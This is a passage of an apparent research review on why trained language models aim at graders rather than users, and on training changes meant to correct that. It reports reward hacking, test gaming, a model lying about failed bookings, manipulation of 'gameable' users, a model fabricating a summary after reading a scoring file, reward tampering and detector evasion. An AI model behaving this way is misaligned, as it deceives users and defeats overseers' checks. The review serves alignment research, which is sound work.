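Split personas help explain when a model attends to graders. They don't explain the grader gap, because the two copies receive identical tasks and should bring out the same character. That character must still be using its belief about the grader, or both copies would write the same code. A split between characters also doesn't obviously explain why a model mentions graders more as training goes on, unless training strengthens the exam candidate or brings it out more often.

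Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs. They suggest that a model might rely on habits for satisfying users in ordinary chat but reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training.

### Motivated reasoning

A model's talk of graders may also be an excuse. Training for capability gives a model a strong tendency to finish tasks. When finishing a task requires breaking a promise, the model has to reconcile this with its image of itself as a good assistant, and "the grader wants it" is a convenient justification. Models sometimes work out correctly how a task will be graded, then conclude, implausibly, that the grader must be rewarding them for breaking the rules.

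The promise experiment counts against this as a full explanation. The copy that broke its promise only 9% of the time had read that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. If the model had only needed an excuse to finish, this should have been a very good one.

Motivated reasoning is an even harder way to explain the experiments on coding style, since a model wouldn't need to excuse using double quotes. And if thoughts about the grader were only justifications after the fact, suppressing the representation of the grader shouldn't have lowered Fable 5's reward. Motivated reasoning probably explains some individual transcripts better than it explains the results as a whole.

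### Acting on a belief about the grader

The results partly support the view that trained agents infer whatever reward training supplies. As that view predicts, reinforcement learning seems to have made o3 more responsive to what it believed graders reward. But a meta-learner in a bandit game has to discover the reward rule from evidence and then act on it. These experiments test only whether the model acts on its belief, because o3 got that belief from the invented documents. A model might faithfully follow a grader's known preference and still be bad at working out an unknown one.

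These results are evidence against the view that trained policies need not pursue any inferred reward, if that view means that fixed habits explain everything a model does. A habit of writing loops would produce loops in both copies. Habits may still explain much of what models do, especially in the unmodified Kimi K2.5, whose average gap on comprehensions was only 2 points. The results also do not contradict Turner's narrower claim about reward optimisers, because none of these experiments made a model choose between getting the reward and finishing the task. In the style experiments, the model could use the style the grader rewarded and still finish the task. In the promise task, when the grader rewarded completion, finishing the code also earned the reward.

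None of these models was trained in an assistance game, so the results are weak evidence about what such training would produce. They suggest that a model trained on a grader's scores won't reliably come to aim to satisfy the human's preferences, even when it has learned what they are. The fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-120b moved towards users' preferences, so further training can change whose preferences a model follows, at least a little.

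A model with a settled goal of pleasing graders should not only respond to its beliefs about them but also pursue that goal across many kinds of task, sacrifice something for it, and look for new ways to achieve it. The late o3 checkpoint broke a promise for the grader's sake, which is a sacrifice of a sort if the model cares about promises. But Højmark and colleagues can't tell whether a model that follows the grader values the grader's approval for its own sake, wants it as a means to something else, or has only learned to act on its beliefs about the grader when a task looks like training.

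## Changes to training that would shift inference from the grader to the human

An agent that infers what its reward depends on will settle on the user's wishes only if nothing else predicts the reward better. In ordinary training, the grader's criterion usually predicts it better. A developer can try to shift the inference toward the user by changing what the reward depends on, limiting what the agent can learn about the grader, or influencing what the agent assumes when it sees a reward. Most of the evidence on these changes comes from games, small models and simulated users.

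### Scoring an action the agent didn't take

Suppose the coding assistant can write to the file that stores its score. The user's wishes then hardly affect the reward, because editing the file pays more than any program could. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, describe a way to remove the benefit of such tampering. A supervisor scores possible actions, taking their long-term consequences into account, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. Each step of training goes like this:

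1. The agent draws an action *a* from its policy and carries it out.
2. It draws another action *k*, the *query*, from the same policy, independently of *a*.
3. The supervisor scores *k*. If *a* interfered with the scoring, the agent receives an altered score, *d*.
4. The update makes *k* more or less likely, depending on *d*:

Δw = η · d · ∇ log π(k | s).

This is the ordinary policy-gradient update, except that it strengthens an action other than the one the agent took. To see why this helps, suppose the assistant is equally likely to submit its program or edit the score file. The supervisor gives 1 for submitting and 0 for editing, but an edit adds 5 to the score recorded at that step. With ordinary feedback, submitting earns 1 and editing earns 5, so training favours editing.

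With decoupled feedback, the extra 5 is added to half of the scores for *each* query, because whether the assistant edits the file doesn't depend on which action the supervisor is judging. Submitting averages 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 and editing averages 0 + 2.5 = 2.5, so submitting is ahead by 1, as the supervisor intended.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a three-dimensional game in which an agent collects apples. The agent received its feedback through the distance between two blocks, and it could push the blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

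| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, which the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval and looking only one step ahead, which removed any reason for the agent to seek out the blocks. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. The supervisor was a network already trained on the true rewards, so the experiment shows what happens when the approval is very accurate.

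The method also assumes that tampering raises every score by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues think this is often unrealistic, since an action might raise only its own score. Faulty tests can also change scores unevenly. If the mailing-list tests count two capitalizations of an address as two addresses, they mark down only the program the user wants. Decoupling doesn't correct this kind of error, because it only protects good feedback from the agent.

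### Rating the result

Decoupled approval requires a supervisor to foresee the consequences of an action that nobody took. Ordinary ratings also require foresight, and the assistant can influence what the rater expects. Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has none. A suitable television would be worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the assistant claims that one of the televisions is 8K and she is 90% convinced, she expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from buying it. If the assistant admits that none is, she expects 0. She will therefore rate the false claim higher if she gives her rating at the end of the conversation. Once the television arrives, the false claim has left her with −1, whereas the honest answer would have left her with 0.

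*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) postpones the rating. A simulated shopper talks to the assistant and decides what to buy, a language model simulates the outcome, and the shopper rates the assistant only after that. The simulation may be inaccurate, but if the simulator never reads the conversation, the assistant has no incentive to mislead it.

A study with 200 people compared the two methods in ten shopping scenarios. Half the people talked to an assistant trained on immediate ratings, and half to one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. At the end of the conversation, the two assistants were rated about equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After people learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. Regret, measured by whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64% with the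 first and 23% with the second. On a scale where an unsuitable purchase counts as −1 and the cheapest suitable one as 1, outcomes averaged −0.16 with the first and 0.43 with the second.

These differences are large, but the study used small models in a setting where one fact determined whether a purchase was a mistake. The researchers also assigned each participant's requirements, so they knew what each person was supposed to want. People who bought nothing received no further information, so an assistant that talked someone out of a good purchase would probably have kept its rating. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss consequences that develop over many stages.

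A developer of a coding assistant could often skip the simulation and run the program. The user would see the cleaned list and might notice that one subscriber is still on it twice, but only if she checked. Some bugs also take months to appear.

### When the user is the grader

Letting the user give the reward makes the grader and the user the same person, but it can still train a model to deceive that user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. The users couldn't see the error and gave lower ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

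In a setting resembling therapy, the researchers made some users *gameable*, meaning they gave good ratings to a model that encouraged their harmful wishes. Notes in the model's memory described each user's character. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others sensible advice. For example, two versions of a user called Mateo sent the same message about losing his temper at work and at home. The model praised the "independent" Mateo for recognising the harm he was doing, but told the "gullible" Mateo that his staff were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

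The model inferred quite accurately how each user gave ratings, which was the hidden task variable in this training. The users were language models following the researchers' instructions, so the experiment can't show how many real people would rate an assistant this way. It does show that good feedback from the other 98% of users wouldn't protect the people who do. When the researchers made the clues to a user's character subtler, some models had a little more trouble telling the users apart.

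Postponing the ratings would presumably have exposed the false bookings, since the users would have arrived without a ticket. But a delayed rating reflects only the consequences the user has seen by then, so it might not have helped gameable Mateo, who could remain pleased with the advice for a long time. In another setting, users who followed harmful advice enjoyed the result at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.

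### Rewarding what the user wanted when the tests are wrong

A developer can also keep the tests and add episodes in which some of them are deliberately wrong. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses such tasks to evaluate models, though not to train them. The model received a programming problem with a correct description and a set of tests that included one wrong answer. It had three attempts, saw which outputs the tests expected, and could withdraw if it noticed a mistake. Passing every test, including the wrong one, counted as gaming the task.

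Their results suggest that ordinary training makes this behaviour more common. They compared four openly available models before and after reinforcement learning. Across eight kinds of task, the trained versions gamed the task 32% to 170% more often. On the coding tasks alone, they did so about four times as often, an average increase of 301%. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some earlier versions weren't competent enough to cheat. Telling models not to exploit the flaw, or letting them withdraw, reduced the gaming but didn't end it.

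To use such tasks for training, the developer would let the model see the faulty tests but base the reward on an independent check. For the mailing list, the check could be a corrected set of tests, or a person who has asked the user about capitals. The model would receive a reward of 1 for writing the program the user wants, or for pointing out that the tests contradict her request.

Højmark and colleagues' objection to adding training tasks also applies here, because the new check is another grader that a model can learn to anticipate.

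The objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on the check's mistakes. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 tasks, and the tests contradict the user in 100 of them. The independent check sides with the user in 90 of those and repeats the tests' mistake in 10. This gives the following total rewards for three rules that the model might follow:

| Rule | Tests set the reward | Independent check sets the reward |
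|---|---|---|
| Satisfy the tests | 1,000 | 910 |
| Do what the user wants | 900 | 990 |
| Satisfy whatever sets the reward | 1,000 | 990 to 1,000 |

A model that satisfies whatever sets the reward used to get 100 more rewards than a model that follows the user. Now it gets at most 10 more, and only if it can predict where the check will go wrong. If the ten mistakes are scattered at random, the program the user wants has a 90% chance of being rewarded in each conflict, so the model does best by writing that program every time and gains nothing by thinking about the check. If all ten mistakes involve dates, a model can learn to follow the user except on dates and get the full 1,000.

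An independent check therefore has to be accurate, and the agent must be unable to predict the check's remaining mistakes. Even then, training would favour neither the grader-follower nor the model that follows the user as an end in itself.

Checks used in training tend to develop predictable gaps because the agent searches for them. Uesato and colleagues found that the tampering detector in the apple game caught all tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. An agent that had trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before they entered the training data. With the booking tool, the veto stopped the model being trained from learning to lie about its success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. It told one man who was worried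 about subtitles at a film festival that they could be tiring and suggested he try a trailer first.

Uesato and colleagues suggest also using a detector to decide whether to release a model. If the detector's result never affects the weights, training doesn't reward the agent for working out how to pass. But if a developer keeps retraining the model until a version passes, the detector becomes a slower grader.

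### Hiding the grader and varying it

An agent can exploit the difference between the grader and the user only if it can find out what it is. Training environments often make this easy. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, a model found a file containing the grading script and added irrelevant code because the script checked for it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe Claude Sonnet 3.7 summarizing a set of articles, one of which turned out to be missing. It read the scoring file, saw that only the format affected the score, and made up a summary of the missing article.

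Moving such files out of the model's reach is easy and probably worth doing whatever else a developer does. Removing every cue is much harder, because the kind of task, the folder layout and the wording of the request may also be cues.

Varying the graders makes the remaining cues less useful. Suppose ten programmers write tests for the same kinds of request, and each gets a different common wish wrong. For any one wish, nine of the ten sets of tests reward the program the user wants. An agent that can't tell who wrote the tests earns the most reward on average by giving the user that program. If the agent can recognise a programmer by how she names her files, it can adjust to her mistake, and the variety doesn't help. Variety also can't remove a mistake that all ten make, such as taking every request literally.

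Some evidence suggests that training works less well when the model knows about its grader. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Schoen and colleagues, in which alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. This may be because such a model learns what earns a reward in the training settings while its aims stay the same. Højmark and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. The cause might also be some other change in the model that accompanies greater awareness, such as more reinforcement learning.

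Removing the cues could change what the model aims at or only hide it, probably depending on when the developer removes them. Early in training, if a model can't find out anything useful about the grader, thinking about the grader doesn't raise its score, so updates wouldn't tend to strengthen that habit. Later, the model may already have the habit, and training without cues would give it few chances to appear and so few chances for an update to weaken it.

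Experiments on a different kind of bad behaviour show how this might go wrong. Models trained to write insecure code that users didn't ask for often begin to misbehave in general, for example by giving dangerous advice, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as Python code, so someone who tested the model only on ordinary questions would have missed the problem.

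Training on the good conversations *after* the insecure code worked better. After 10,000 of them, only 0.41% of answers to the code-like prompts were misaligned. But Dubiński and colleagues also describe a result from Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who gave safety training to models that had learned reward hacking. The models then behaved well in chat, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on some agentic tests. None of these experiments removed cues about a grader, but they suggest that a model can keep a habit in contexts that the later training didn't cover.

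A released coding assistant will encounter tests constantly, because users' projects are full of them. A model that had never seen a test during training might not know what to do with one, and a model that had learned to satisfy tests before the developer hid them might go back to doing so. To check whether hiding the cues had changed the model's aim, the developer could give two copies of the model opposite beliefs about the grader, as in the experiments on o3. If the aim had changed, the copies should behave more alike than copies of a model trained with the cues visible.

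### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

A developer who can't fix a grader can instead change the request to ask for what the grader rewards. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on solutions to programming problems that only returned the answer to the one visible test. During training, they added an instruction to each problem, such as one asking for code that works on the provided test case and fails on other inputs. They removed the instruction when they tested the model.

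The instruction is meant to explain the behaviour away. Suppose a learner is 90% confident that it should be an assistant that does what people ask, and 10% confident that it should be one that games tests whatever people ask. It then sees a normal request followed by a solution that games the test. The obedient assistant would produce this solution 2% of the time, and the other would produce it 90% of the time. Bayes' rule gives 0.018 against 0.09, so confidence in obedience falls to 17%. If the request had *asked* for a solution that games the test, both would have produced it 90% of the time, and confidence would have stayed at 90%. A network doesn't literally do this calculation, but the updates may have a similar effect, because a model that already games tests when asked needs little change to fit an example in which the request asks for it.

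All of the training solutions in this experiment were hacks, but with two of the four instructions Wichers and colleagues tried, the model solved more problems properly after training than before. Instructions about unrelated matters worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing. The method also reduced flattery, harassment and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

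The method is sensitive to wording, though. In the experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the instructions that most strongly bring out the bad behaviour in the model before training. In four of the five cases they examined, the correlation between how strongly an instruction brought out the behaviour and how well it worked was between 0.57 and 0.90. The heuristic failed in the fifth case, where the model hadn't yet learned to follow instructions.

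These experiments trained models to copy examples, and the results may differ with reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues found inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

In the mailing list example, the training request might state that the tests define what counts as a duplicate, even where a user might disagree. The rule "do what the request says" would then predict the reward perfectly, even if nobody fixed the tests. It is less clear what the model would learn about *unstated* wishes, because during training it would be following explicit instructions to disregard them.

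The larger problem is that the bad behaviour may come back when a prompt resembles the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model behaved well with no instruction, but it gave misaligned answers even under a harmless one, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". In another experiment, they used inoculation on a model that was learning to impersonate Hitler. Without inoculation, models claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time in the relevant format. Most inoculated models almost never did, but they made the claim nearly every time when given the training instruction again. Some also made it when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

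To a human reader, some triggers look nothing like the training instruction. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour if it puts the network into an internal state close to the one the training instruction produced. Similarity between internal states predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity between the texts did, so measuring it might help developers find triggers they wouldn't have thought of.

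"Make the tests pass" is an ordinary request to a coding assistant, and someone who types it usually wants working code. A model inoculated with similar words might take it as permission to cheat.

The risk seems smaller when a model learns from its own output, as it does in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions while instructing it to do so. When later given the same instruction with other questions, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written them. Training on self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

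### Reasons, principles and a separate goal predictor

An assistant can write the same program to serve the user, to pass a test or out of habit, so a developer can add the reason to each training example. For example, the reason might be that the user's code converts every address to lower case, so she probably regards addresses that differ only in capitals as the same. A written principle would supply the reason for many examples at once. One such principle is that when a test conflicts with a request, the assistant should follow the request and report the conflict.

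The closest evidence is another experiment from Dubiński and colleagues, in which the training examples included the reasoning behind each deliberately wrong trivia answer (for example, that the user wanted a wrong answer). Misaligned answers under the training instruction fell from 18.4% to 3.1%. When the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the final answers from the same source, the rate still fell to 6.3%, so most of the drop had another cause. The reasoning accounts for the further fall from 6.3% to 3.1%.

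Reinforcement learning can also distort a model's reasoning. When Williams and colleagues trained models on user ratings, the models' reasoning in a private scratchpad came to justify whatever had earned good ratings. More reasoning doesn't by itself make models more faithful to the user. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests, models gamed tasks slightly more often when they had more room to think, though this varied between tasks. If a developer teaches the assistant to cite the user's wishes and then rewards it for passing faulty tests, it may learn to cite those wishes while doing whatever passes the tests.

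A stricter arrangement would separate learning what the user wants from learning how to achieve it. One network would predict the user's goal from her messages and files, as AssistanceZero's goal head did for Minecraft houses, and a planner would look for the program that best fits the prediction. The developer would train the predictor only on evidence about users, such as their answers to direct questions, and use the training reward to train only the planner. Training against the grader could then improve the assistant's code without changing what it predicts the user wants.

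This requires the true goals behind real requests, which developers would mostly have to guess, as they do when they build simulated users. The predictor also needs accurate estimates of its own uncertainty, and Uesato and colleagues point out that getting these from neural networks is an unsolved problem. A capable planner may find a program that the predictor wrongly rates as ideal, much as the agent in the apple game found the gaps in the detector. If the reward still updates the planner, the planner might learn to ignore the prediction whenever it conflicts with the grader's score.

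### Retraining the mailing-list assistant

Suppose a developer wants to retrain the assistant from the opening episode, which had no user to ask questions and only a dozen sample lists to satisfy.

A person with a real mailing list first records what she wants, including that capitals don't matter, and then sends the assistant only the short request. She answers any questions the assistant asks. Some of the project's tests are wrong about capitals and others are wrong about something else, but the assistant's score doesn't depend on the tests. After the assistant submits its program, someone runs it on the person's list and shows her which addresses it removed and which it kept. A reviewer then reads her recorded wishes, but not the assistant's explanation, and decides whether the program did what she wanted. Reviewers change from task to task, and nothing in the project identifies them.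 The assistant has no access to the scores.

The assistant now earns more by asking about capitals than by guessing. If it starts with even odds on what she wants and the reviewer is right 95% of the time, guessing earns 0.5 on average and asking first earns 0.95. Serving her wishes also earns more than satisfying the tests wherever the two conflict. The assistant could do better only by predicting the reviewers' mistakes, and it has little evidence for that because the reviewers change and are not identified, except where most of them share a misconception.

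This setup depends on a reviewer who knows the user's wishes and sees the actual result, on deliberately faulty tests, and on the assistant not knowing who is reviewing. Removing any of these would weaken the incentive to serve the user rather than the grader. If she rated the assistant herself straight after the conversation, it could raise its score by sounding confident. If the tests were always right, passing them would earn as much reward as serving her. If one reviewer judged everything, the assistant could learn that reviewer's blind spots. Decoupled approval would matter mainly if the developer couldn't keep the scores out of the assistant's reach.

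This is far more expensive than running a dozen tests, so a developer could afford it for only a fraction of the tasks. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels had a large effect, but those agents could not tell which levels were unusual. A language model might learn to distinguish the tasks where a person answers questions, and serve the user only in those while aiming to pass the tests in the rest. The developer would have to make the other tasks look the same, for example by having a simulated user answer questions in them. Where only faulty tests are available, inoculation could limit what the model learns from them, at the risk of creating triggers. Examples with reasons would be most useful before reinforcement learning starts, so that the model gets early practice in serving the user.

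Even if all these changes worked, the user's wishes would predict reward only as well as the reviewers' verdicts do. One model might serve the user because it learned to care about doing so, and another because reviewers approve of it. Both would earn the same reward and behave almost identically. Which one the developer gets would depend on what the model was like before this training and on what the network learns most easily.

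The difference could matter after release, when nobody reviews the program, and on work whose results users can't judge, such as a security system that seems fine until someone attacks it. A developer can get some warning by keeping whole categories of conflict out of training and then testing the assistant on them. For example, if the assistant learned from faulty tests about capitals and dates, the developer could see what it does when a user wants her unsubscribed contacts left out but the test expects them to stay. If it leaves them out, that would show that it serves the user beyond the conflicts it was rewarded for, at least in tasks that someone can still check.
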